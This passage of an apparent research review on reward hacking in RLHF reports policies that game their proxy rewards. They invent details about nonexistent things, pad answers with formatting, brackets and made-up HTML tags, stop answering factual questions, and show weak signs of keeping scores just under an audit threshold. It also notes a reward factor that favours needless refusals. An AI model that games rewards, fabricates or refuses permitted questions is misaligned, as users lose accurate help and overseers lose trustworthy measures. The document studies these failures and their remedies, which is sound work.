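The researchers tested the SFT models and the twelve trained policies for particular habits, using two sets of questions. One set had 300 ordinary factual questions, and the other had about 300 questions on studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that do not exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest answer to a question in the second set would be that the model can't verify such a thing. A Gemma 4 judge classified the answers, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline case.

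| Policy | Proxy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (SFT only) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (SFT only) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained against the Qwen proxy answered nearly everything and almost always invented details. The SFT models already did this most of the time, so reinforcement learning strengthened an existing habit. The change under the Llama proxy was much larger. Those policies mostly stopped answering, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. This looks diligent and cuts down on invention, but it also meant that the Llama policy answered almost no factual questions correctly. (The test cut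 responses off at 512 tokens, which may have stopped some long ones before they reached an answer.)

Neither proxy could check facts, but they scored unsupported claims differently. On the SFT models' responses, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than admissions of uncertainty, while the gold models scored them 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations lower. The Llama proxy made no distinction between the two on the Qwen SFT model's responses. After training, it scored the Qwen policy's invented details about half a standard deviation lower than admissions of uncertainty.

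The paper concludes that policies learn whatever their proxy scores highly. This fits the Qwen proxy better than the Llama proxy. On the Llama SFT model's responses, the Llama proxy scored invention 0.56 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, yet training against it made the Llama policy invent less. This is possibly because the comparison omits responses that neither invent anything nor admit uncertainty, such as advice on where to look. If those scored higher still, the policy would have learned to give them.

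These habits barely affected the gold curve, because few of the 500 prompts behind it were questions without an answer. The gold models did score invented details far lower, but the average can stay flat even when scores fall sharply on an uncommon kind of prompt.

The researchers also tested how much of the unbacked proxy gain came from surface features. They wrote programs that each removed one feature from a response, such as formatting, disclaimers or lists of resources, without changing the remaining words, and then rescored the response. Under the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked gain for the Qwen policy and 8% for the Llama policy. Under the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4%, and lists of resources for about 5%.

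The Qwen policy learned its formatting pattern during training. At step 100, formatting's share was −20%, because the gold models still scored it higher than the proxy did. Best-of-n, which involves no training, showed no unbacked gain from formatting.

Shortening a response usually changes its content, so the researchers instead estimated the effect of length by comparing the responses that the three seeds gave to the same prompt at the same point in training. Length accounted for 14% to 30% of the unbacked gain. The share was largest for the Qwen policy with the Llama proxy, whose responses grew the most. This estimate is a correlation and overlaps with the one for formatting. Length and all the removable features together explained at most about half of the unbacked gain, so habits of content like those in the table could account for much of the rest.

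Reinforcement learning did not increase sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken view. The researchers asked the same 300 factual questions with a hint added, such as a wrong answer that the user tentatively suggests. Among responses that committed to either the right or the wrong answer, such a hint raised the share choosing the wrong one by 57 percentage points for the Qwen SFT model and 64 for the Llama SFT model. Reinforcement learning changed these increases by no more than 9 points in any combination of policy and proxy, though the estimate for the Llama policy with the Llama proxy is very uncertain because that policy so rarely committed to an answer.

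The gold models scored agreement with a wrong suggestion 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than other responses, while the proxies scored the two about equally. The proxies therefore gave the policies no reason to become more or less sycophantic, which may explain why there was no clear change in sycophancy. Another explanation is that the training prompts rarely contained false premises, so the policies had few chances to learn to agree with them. Few prompts directly invited invention either, and it still changed, but a policy can learn to add confident detail on almost any prompt, whereas it can learn to agree with mistakes only when users make them. Sycophancy may change when policies are trained on conversations full of users' opinions.

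### More comparisons, and shared pretraining

Training a proxy on more comparisons reduced the unbacked gain. In best-of-64 sampling, the capture index, averaged over all nine pairings of the three families, fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. The study did not repeat this test with reinforcement learning.

Whether the proxy and policy came from the same model family made much less difference. In best-of-n sampling at n = 64, the capture index differed by at most 0.027 between same-family and cross-family pairs. A proxy from the same pretrained model as the policy might be easier to exploit because the two could share blind spots, and proxies did overrate responses from their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations. But they did so even for a single random response, before any selection.

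Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. At 4 nats the difference in the index was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.10, and it stayed within about 0.02 of zero up to 64 nats. We would expect this from a constant bonus, because RLOO's baseline cancels it. The bonus still matters when using the proxy to compare models from different families, because it favours one of them. The reinforcement learning evidence covers only two families, and proxies trained mainly on their own family's responses might behave differently.

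### Runs in which gold reward collapsed

Wolf and colleagues saw a much worse outcome with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy and a 70-million-parameter proxy. In their first round of training, gold reward fell steeply once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats and ended below zero. The main runs in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reached similar divergences without a comparable fall.

A collapse can happen even when the proxy isn't small. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy to summarise Reddit posts. Their proxy was the same size and was trained on 116,000 pairs labelled by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and set β to 0.01.

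Before reinforcement learning, the gold model scored the policy's summaries above the human-written ones 15.7% of the time. This win rate peaked at 55.8%, then fell to 21.0% by step 2,000, averaged over three seeds. Gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 nats, while proxy reward kept rising. The proxy's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own summaries dropped towards 50%, the level of random guessing. One of the final summaries opens "talks/ possible dates/ feelings for girl/ situation changed" and continues in the same way.

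The final summaries also did poorly with two other judges, beating the human-written ones in 28.6% of comparisons with GPT-4.1 Nano as judge and 13.3% with Gemma 3. Ono and colleagues report these judges' results only for the end of training, so the estimate of how far quality fell depends on the gold model alone, but the sample text leaves little doubt that it fell.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. A program measured true accuracy, so the experiment didn't need a gold model. Without a KL penalty, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% in a single run. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to raise its score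 with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. It reached 20.7% accuracy, compared with 52.1% when the program supplied the reward. The judge was not a reward model trained on preferences, but the experiment shows that a collapse can be real rather than an artefact of an imperfect gold model.

### What might separate a plateau from a collapse

The runs with learned reward models differ in many ways at once:

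| | *Rent-Seeking Language Models* | Wolf and colleagues | Ono and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Plateau | Collapse | Collapse |
| Policy | Qwen3 1.7B or Llama 3.2 1B | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
| Proxy | Qwen3 1.7B or Llama 3.2 1B | Pythia 70M | Pythia 1B |
| Training pairs for the proxy | 3,000 or 20,000 | 1,000 | 116,000 |
| β | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Training steps | 600 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
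| Longest response allowed | 1,024 tokens | 256 tokens | 53 tokens |

The values of β are only roughly comparable, because the effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. Still, the penalty was substantial in the plateau runs, where β was 0.005 and the final divergences of 112 to 261 nats subtracted 0.6 to 1.3 standard deviations from the average reward. In the 410-million-parameter runs, β was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats subtracted only 0.02 points and the policy trained with almost no penalty.

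Some studies have varied β while keeping the rest of the setup fixed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and reversed a quarter of the preference labels. With a single proxy, preventing overoptimization required a β of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably. In the sweep by Ono and colleagues, larger values kept the policy closer to the reference but limited its improvement. A very small β therefore probably contributed to the collapse in the 410-million-parameter experiment, but the collapse at β = 0.01 shows that a somewhat larger penalty doesn't guarantee a plateau.

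*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using the same policy and preference data for each. Larger proxies led to higher final gold reward, although the largest were used for twice as many PPO steps because training against them was slower. Wolf and colleagues likewise got better results with 160 million parameters than with 70 million. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the proxy in the Reddit experiment was about as large as those in the plateau runs.

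In the Reddit experiment, the final win rate rose from 21% to 63% when Ono and colleagues increased the number of preference pairs fivefold, to about 580,000. They ran the larger setting only once and retuned β for it, so the extra data may not account for all of the gain. The number of pairs doesn't explain the difference between the studies, because performance collapsed in one with 116,000 pairs and plateaued in another with 3,000. The source of the pairs also matters. In later rounds, Wolf and colleagues gathered comparisons from the latest policy, and gold reward stayed positive even when they trained the proxy on only the newest 1,000 pairs.

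The model family might also matter, since Pythia is older than Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, but newer models can decline too. Ono and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on general instructions, and its win rate against reference answers fell from 37.8% before reinforcement learning to 26.9% at the end. Pythia does not always collapse, either. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used the same size of Pythia policy, summarisation task and 8-billion-parameter gold model, and reached a win rate of 62.2% after tuning β. Both papers tuned β, so some other detail of the training must account for much of the gap.

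KL divergence also fails to separate the runs that collapsed from those that didn't. The policy that collapsed in the 410-million-parameter experiment had a KL divergence of 200 nats over no more than 256 tokens, or at least 0.8 nats per token. In the plateau runs, the Qwen policies stayed below 0.3 nats per token and the Llama policies ended between 0.3 and 0.9. These results suggest a link between drift per token and collapse, but the Reddit summariser was still near its best at about 1.9 nats per token. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which replaced the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, found similar inconsistency within the Pythia family. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimized severely at KL divergences where the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies did not immediately collapse.

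None of these studies isolates the effect of training length on the plateau. If Ono and colleagues had stopped near the peak, their run would have looked like a success. The plateau runs stopped after 600 steps, so in the Qwen run that peaked at step 370, gold reward had been flat for only 230 steps. Gold curves often have broad peaks, so the plateau could be a stable end point or the top of a curve that would have fallen later. Continuing the same runs unchanged for several thousand more steps would help settle this.

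## Remedies tested at small scale

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but does not correct the reward model's errors. Most other remedies are meant to reduce those errors or the reward a policy gains by exploiting them. Researchers have combined several reward models, retrained the reward model as the policy changed, checked some training responses against the gold reward, and redesigned the reward model.

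### Combining several reward models

Reward models that train on the same comparisons from different random seeds tend to agree about ordinary responses and may disagree about unusual ones. Disagreement is therefore a warning that a high score could be a mistake, and a program can measure it without knowing the gold reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three rules for turning the scores of such a group, called an ensemble, into one reward:

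- The mean rule averages the scores.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
- The uncertainty-weighted rule takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose that five reward models score two responses, and λ is 0.5:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| B | 1.3 from every model | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

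The mean rule ranks A above B because of a single inflated score, while the other two rules rank B higher. The worst-case rule overrates a response only if every member does. It has no setting to tune, but it can give a good response a low reward because of one member's mistakenly low score.

The researchers tested the rules with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels reversed at random, which is about how often human labelers disagree. The five members of each ensemble were all trained on the full dataset and differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data.

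In best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles raised the gold reward by about 30% over the average single member when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy (the paper's abstract gives 70%). Gold reward did not decline under the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, but overoptimization still occurred under the mean rule with noisy labels. The gains were measured at the largest n, where a single reward model may be past its peak, so choosing a smaller n might have recovered part of the difference.

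Ensembles worked less well under PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward, whereas a single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which lowered gold reward. The penalty and the ensemble may work well together because the penalty keeps the policy near familiar text, where the ensemble has fewer errors to correct.

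With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO under the mean rule, but by only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ at 0.1. The larger increase shows that the policy trained on the mean exploited the ensemble by moving towards responses that some members overrated.

Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. Fine-tuning several copies of a small model takes far less compute than pretraining a larger one, but every copy must then score every response. The ensembles also helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy's 1.4 billion. In the main PPO comparison, however, the researchers picked each method's β by its final gold reward, which nobody could do in ordinary training.

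### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can only catch errors on which its members differ. If all five models score a response 3.8 when it deserves 1.0, the variance is zero and all three rules return 3.8.

Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models helps less when the models share even part of their errors. Suppose that each model's errors are normal, independent of the gold reward and equal to it in variance, and that half of the error variance is common to all the models. An increase of 1 in a single model's score then corresponds to an expected gold gain of 0.5. Averaging five models raises this gain to 0.63, and adding more models can raise it to at most 0.67. If the models shared no errors, averaging five would raise it to 0.83.

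Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model probably share many errors. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* credits this finding partly to *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). An obvious response is to build the ensemble from different pretrained models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tests this by training a Qwen policy on the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen proxy and one from a Llama proxy.

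Training with the ensemble brought the final gold reward to 1.78, compared with 1.67 for the same policy trained on the Qwen proxy alone, and cut the share of proxy gain without a matching gold gain from 41% to 22%. But the policy's win rate against the SFT model, as scored by the two Gemma judges, fell from 66.6% to 61.4%. The ensemble results come from only two seeds, whose win rates differed noticeably, though the reported spread implies that both were below 66.6%.

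This ensemble also worked when measured by gold reward. The main results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* are gold scores too, so the two studies conflict less than the judges' assessments suggest. The earlier results might also have looked worse under a different judge.

The earlier ensembles also had more errors to correct. Random label errors affect each training run somewhat differently, which creates disagreement that an ensemble can use. The Qwen and Llama proxies learned from consistent gold labels, after the researchers had removed the closest pairs. The single-proxy policy had also levelled off instead of collapsing, so there was less damage to prevent. An ensemble of two also gives less protection than an ensemble of five.

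Response length may explain why the judges rated the result unfavourably. The ensemble's responses averaged 728 tokens, compared with 424 for the single proxy. Training against the Llama proxy alone had lengthened the Qwen policy's responses even more, and their gold scores rose slightly with length. The judges may have given less credit for the extra text than the gold models did. The study did not test this explanation, and neither the judges nor the gold models measure quality perfectly.

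### Fresh labels between rounds

Iterated RLHF trains a new reward model between rounds of policy training, using new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with the 410-million-parameter policy described earlier. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new proxy on the labels and trained the policy against that proxy.

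They varied three parts of the procedure:

| Part | Options | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Everything pooled |
| Reward | Newest proxy, the mean or minimum of all proxies so far, or one proxy with averaged weights | Newest proxy, trained on the pooled data |
| Starting policy | Last round's policy, a blend of its weights with earlier ones, or the SFT model | SFT model |

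Pooling the pairs from all rounds helped most at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, pooling gave the proxy four times as much data, which may account for much of its advantage. But gold reward also stayed positive when the proxy trained on only the newest pairs, with no more data than in the first round, so quantity can't be the only benefit of later rounds. The newest pairs came from a trained policy, so they covered text closer to what the next policy would generate.

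Combining proxies from different rounds was less useful. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging neither their scores nor their weights clearly beat using the newest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, the mean and worst-case ensembles did much better and came close to the result from pooled data.

The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third. Every version still showed some overoptimization after the fourth round.

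Starting each round from the last policy was risky because its undesirable behaviour carried over. In one such series, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy. When a policy writes nearly the same response every time, the new reward model has few alternatives to reinforce. Blending the weights with earlier ones led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. Restarting from the SFT model avoids the problem but discards whatever the last policy had learned.

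### The predicted gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to estimate how much fresh labels should help. They assumed that the coefficients a and b stay the same in every round, and that distances add up across rounds when measured as d = √KL. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. Each round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)) to the gold reward, so the total is

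R = d (a − b ln d + b ln k).

The gain over a single round covering the same distance is b · d · ln k. Fresh labels remove part of the loss that b describes, but not the loss that lowers a, such as loss from random noise in the scores, because each new reward model has just as much of it.

With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.4 and a total of 20 nats, the formula gives:

| Rounds | Gold reward | Added by the last round |
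|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | — |
| 2 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 3.76 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 4.27 | 0.51 |

The formula can't hold for many rounds, because it would let the gold reward grow without limit at a fixed total distance. This happens because the law's slope is infinite at d = 0, which makes very short rounds look far too productive. The formula is doubtful even at four rounds, since each would cover only 1.25 nats.

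The shrinking gains match what Wolf and colleagues observed, but their experiment doesn't test the formula. Their best version restarted each round from the SFT model, so the distances from successive rounds didn't accumulate. Its later rounds did better because the reward model improved, which changed the coefficients. The version closest to the formula, in which each round continued from the last policy, was the one that failed to recover. The formula describes rounds that divide a fixed distance, but every round in the experiment lasted 6,000 steps, even if the gold reward had already started to fall.

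### Written feedback and earlier updates

Continuing training from the latest policy can work if the reward model is updated soon enough. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories. Their policy is much larger than Wolf and colleagues', but the design is similar. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert, and its scores out of 100 served as the gold reward. The proxy was a second copy of Qwen3-8B that graded each story.

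The expert wrote a full critique before each score, and the proxy learned from both. In the main version, the proxy first trained to reproduce the expert's critiques of stories from the untrained policy. Every few hundred steps, the expert graded new stories from the current policy, the proxy trained on those critiques, and reinforcement learning resumed from where it had stopped.

Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points and took roughly 100,000 graded stories. Ye and Benton report the other methods' gains as shares of that gain. Training against the original proxy achieved only 8% before overoptimization set in. Regular fine-tuning on critiques achieved about 80% with up to twenty times fewer expert grades than direct training, and the full gain with three times fewer. Overoptimization set in sooner with a proxy trained only on the numerical scores, so the text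 of the critiques mattered.

Another remedy was to update the proxy's instructions instead of its weights, by giving it a new grading rubric in each round. This recovered up to 35% with about 3,000 expert grades, but nearly all the improvement came before the second update. After every 50 training steps, 100 expert grades were used to check for overoptimization, because it proved difficult to reverse.

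The same expert model supplied the feedback and the final scores, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the stories. Training directly on the expert's scores eventually made the output repetitive, so Ye and Benton had to choose where to stop that run. The gain at that point, which they treat as the full gain, is therefore a practical reference point rather than a measured peak in quality.

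### Occasional gold checks during training

Instead of retraining the proxy, a developer can use a small number of gold scores directly in the reward. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tests this under the name of audits. The program checks each response with probability p. An unchecked response earns its proxy score, and a checked one earns

gold − F · max(0, proxy − gold − τ).

The check replaces the proxy score with the gold score and applies a penalty if the proxy score exceeded the gold score by more than a tolerance τ. The researchers set τ so that 90% of the SFT models' responses would not be penalised. F sets the size of the penalty.

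For example, suppose the tolerance τ is 0.8 and a response has a proxy score of 2.5 and a gold score of 1.2. The proxy score is 1.3 too high, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.5. The fine is 2.5 at F = 5 and 25 at F = 50. If the program checks 20% of responses at F = 5 and 2% at F = 50, the expected fine is 0.5 in both cases. Under the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, the two combinations would deter equally well.

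The study compared three such combinations on the Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy, along with several alternatives. Because the checks put gold reward into training, the main measure was how often the Gemma judges preferred the final responses to the SFT model's on 300 prompts. The last three rows have two seeds each and the others three:

| Training reward | Responses checked | Judges' win rate | Gold reward | Tokens per response |
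|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0% | 66.6% | 1.67 | 424 |
| Checks with F = 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 1.72 | 479 |
| Checks with F = 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 1.71 | 416 |
| Checks with F = 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 1.90 | 504 |
| Checks without a fine | 5% | 68.0% | 1.73 | 423 |
| Targeted checks with F = 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% | 1.67 | 470 |
| Gold reward only | 100% | 75.7% | 2.24 | 525 |
| Proxy with a length penalty | 0% | 60.4% | 1.27 | 152 |
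| Lower of two proxy scores | 0% | 61.4% | 1.78 | 728 |

Frequent checks with small fines worked better than rare checks with large ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the checking rate p, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Most of the rise came between 2% and 5%. Going from 5% to 20% added half a point and required four times as many gold scores. The evidence against very rare checks with very large fines is therefore stronger than the evidence for checking as often as possible.

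Large fines make training noisy. Suppose eight responses to a prompt all have a proxy score of 2.5, and the program happens to check only the one in the example. At F = 50, its reward drops to −23.8. RLOO then gives it an advantage of −26.3 and each of the other seven an advantage of about +3.8, even if some of them are just as overrated. The effects cancel over many batches, but a few checked responses dominate each update. In the actual runs, the lowest advantage was −28.7 with 2% checks, −7.5 with 20% and −1.3 without checks.

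More checks also mean more gold reward in training, which could help even without deterrence. At p = 5%, checks with a fine raised the win rate by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for checks without one, so the fine seems to matter more than the extra gold reward at that rate. The study does not include this comparison at 20%.

The targeted version checked a response whenever the Qwen proxy scored it above the Llama proxy by more than a fixed amount. It had the highest win rate of the versions that checked only some responses, but it used more checks than planned. The researchers had set the threshold to catch 5% of the SFT model's responses, and the share rose to 8.2% as the two proxies' scores diverged on the policy's new text. Per thousand checks, the targeted version gained about as much as checking a random 5% of responses.

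The policy can also learn to keep its responses just below a fixed threshold. Slightly more responses than expected, about 3.7%, fell just below it, compared with 0.1% in a run with random checks. The interval for the difference includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion. Random checks have no threshold to exploit, and the resources they require are predictable.

At 5%, a run needs about 15,400 gold scores. These are easy to get when the gold reward is a model, but the same number of human judgments would cost about $4,600 at the roughly 30 cents per comparison that AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers earned. People would also have to score responses on the same scale as the proxy, which is harder than choosing the better of two responses.

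The length penalty lowered both the judges' win rate and the gold reward. The researchers used 150-step pilot runs to choose a strength meant to keep responses near their original length of about 240 tokens, but over 600 steps the responses shrank to 152. Length accounted for only about a fifth of this policy's proxy gain that gold reward did not match, and its longer responses often had slightly higher gold reward, so the penalty removed useful content along with padding. The study tried only one strength in a full run, and a weaker penalty might have done less harm.

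### A reward built from non-negative parts

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the way a reward model turns its internal features into a score. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model multiplies each feature by a positive or negative weight and adds up the results. Their version first converts the features into 1,024 activations, none of which can be negative, and then calculates

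r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄.

The activations θ depend on the response, while the weights Φ are the same for every response. Neither can be negative. During training, the program draws both from learned probability distributions. It adds a small penalty to the usual Bradley–Terry loss to keep those distributions close to ones that favour values near zero. A factor therefore keeps a substantial weight only if it helps predict enough of the comparisons. This is meant to remove most of the influence of accidental cues, such as length.

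The design reduced the influence of length. On a test set in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary reward model. The method also adds only about 8% to training time for a 2-billion-parameter model, whereas an ensemble requires training and running several models.

For the gold-reward test, Duan and colleagues trained proxies from two 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on 40,000 comparisons. They ran best-of-n on 1,000 prompts with up to 405 samples each, a KL divergence of about 5 nats, and measured the gold reward of the chosen responses with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model. With the newer Gemma model, the responses chosen by the ordinary proxy had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold reward. Responses chosen by the new proxy had the highest gold reward.

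Unlike in Gao and colleagues' design, the gold model did not label the training comparisons. It was trained on the same collection of preference data as the proxies, so it may share some of their biases. The test also stopped at 5 nats and did not use a trained policy.

The factors are easier to inspect than an ordinary model's features, and one shows a remaining weakness. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe what activates each of the most heavily weighted factors. One responds strongly to refusals, including "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" in answer to a question about blowing up a balloon. It has a slightly higher weight than a factor for clear step-by-step instructions, probably because refusing is right when a request is harmful. But since no term can be negative, the factor also raises the score of a needless refusal, and only lower values on other factors can offset the increase.

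The method was also used with PPO, on policies of 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 preferred one trained policy to the original Llama model in 50% of comparisons and the original in 22%, with ties in the rest. This shows that training improved the policy, but no policy trained against an ordinary reward model was included, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new design.

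## What carries over from small models to large ones

There is fairly good evidence that the gold curve has the same shape for small and large policies. The evidence is mixed on whether the curve peaks at the same KL divergence, and thin on whether the remedy that works best on a small policy also works best on a large one.

### The shape of the curve

Larger policies overoptimize too. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward rise and then fall as they optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and Dubois and colleagues saw the same pattern in human judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model.

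Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5 policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the reward by checking each answer against a rubric. Three stronger models, not used in training, checked the same answers. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by GPT-4o-mini that all three stronger models rejected. At every policy size, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

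Changing the scorer made a much larger difference. When the larger GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward for the 7-billion-parameter policy, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weaker scorer peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, among models that handle images as well as text, larger ones exploited the reward less, but even at 32 billion parameters the lowest exploitation rate was 11.9%. With a less reliable reward design, the reward pushed models of every size in the wrong direction.

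Some of the habits that produce the overoptimization curve also appear in larger models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* counted formatting in public checkpoints of three of them, Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. The share of responses with structured formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points, respectively, when the developers trained the models on preferences with DPO. It then stayed flat in the final stage, which used checkable rewards and no reward model.

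The paper had no gold curve for these checkpoints, so the extra formatting may have been a real improvement. All three models come from one developer, the Allen Institute for AI, so they are not independent tests. In the small runs, formatting accounted for a large part of the unbacked gain only when the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy. A large model will probably repeat a small model's behaviours only where its own preference data or reward model favours them.

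### The numbers

Gao and colleagues trained their two policies against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. But both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

In the experiments, the larger policy gained less gold reward than the smaller one but did not peak earlier, though it had been expected to overoptimize sooner. The earlier length example shows one way a larger policy could peak sooner. In that example, gold reward peaks at 12.5 nats, when the average answer is five standard deviations longer than the reference policy's. If a larger reference policy already wrote answers one standard deviation longer, optimization could add only four more before the peak. Gold reward would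 then peak at 8 nats and rise by 1.6 instead of 2.5.

Their tentative explanation treats the reference policy as a Bayesian prior. A larger reference policy may model the same human demonstrations more accurately but still be about as many nats away from the text that the proxy scores too highly as a smaller one is. This is plausible, but they tested only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, and list that as a limitation.

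The number of training steps carries over less well. Gao and colleagues' larger policy had moved less in KL after the same number of steps, which would favour a longer run. Raychev and colleagues found the opposite when they trained story-writing policies of four sizes against a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning. The policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the 8-billion one around step 130. The largest policy also reached the highest peak. With a judge that answered immediately, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450. Depending on the judge, a stopping point chosen on a small policy could therefore be more than 300 steps too late for a larger one.

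Final quality changes with size too, though it's often unclear which model deserves the credit. In the Reddit summarisation runs by Huang and colleagues, quality rose from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But the reward models grew along with the policies:

| Size of policy and reward model | Reward model's accuracy on human choices | Its agreement with GPT-3.5 |
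|---|---|---|
| 1B | 63% | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 67% | 73% |
| 6.9B | 69% | 77% |

The smallest policies, with 1 billion parameters, were trained on a reward that disagreed with the final judge more than half the time. This may have contributed to the two runs in which the policy ended up writing words without spaces between them, and it makes the results at this size a poor guide to how larger models behave.

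In the experiments described earlier, gold reward began to fall at points ranging from about 10 to 200 nats. The task, the proxy and response length can evidently shift the peak tenfold or more, even without a change in policy size.

### The ranking of remedies

Raychev and colleagues' comparison of judges is one of the few that cover several policy sizes. The table gives the advantage of judges that answer immediately over judges that reason first, measured by the policy's peak gold rating. All the judges had 4 billion parameters.

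| Policy | Advantage in rating points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

An experiment with only the smallest policy would have shown no clear difference, or favoured the judge that did worse with every larger policy. The intervals cover noise in the story comparisons but not differences between training runs, so the steady growth down the table is less certain than it looks.

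*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows that a remedy for reward exploitation can help smaller models but harm larger ones. Consistency training fine-tunes a model on answers selected from its own output. When researchers applied it to models that already exploited their rewards, it reduced the exploitation in 58% of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. It did so in none of the runs with 70-billion-parameter Llama models, where exploitation rose by 23% on average. The paper suggests that larger models carry out exploitative strategies more coherently, so training for consistency reinforces those strategies. However, there were only ten runs at the larger size, and consistency training isn't a standard remedy for overoptimization in RLHF.

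Most of the remedies described earlier have not been tested across model sizes. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* compared gold checks, an ensemble and a length penalty on a single 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and left tests on larger models to laboratories with more compute. Even among small models, the ranking of remedies isn't stable, as the conflicting results for ensembles show.

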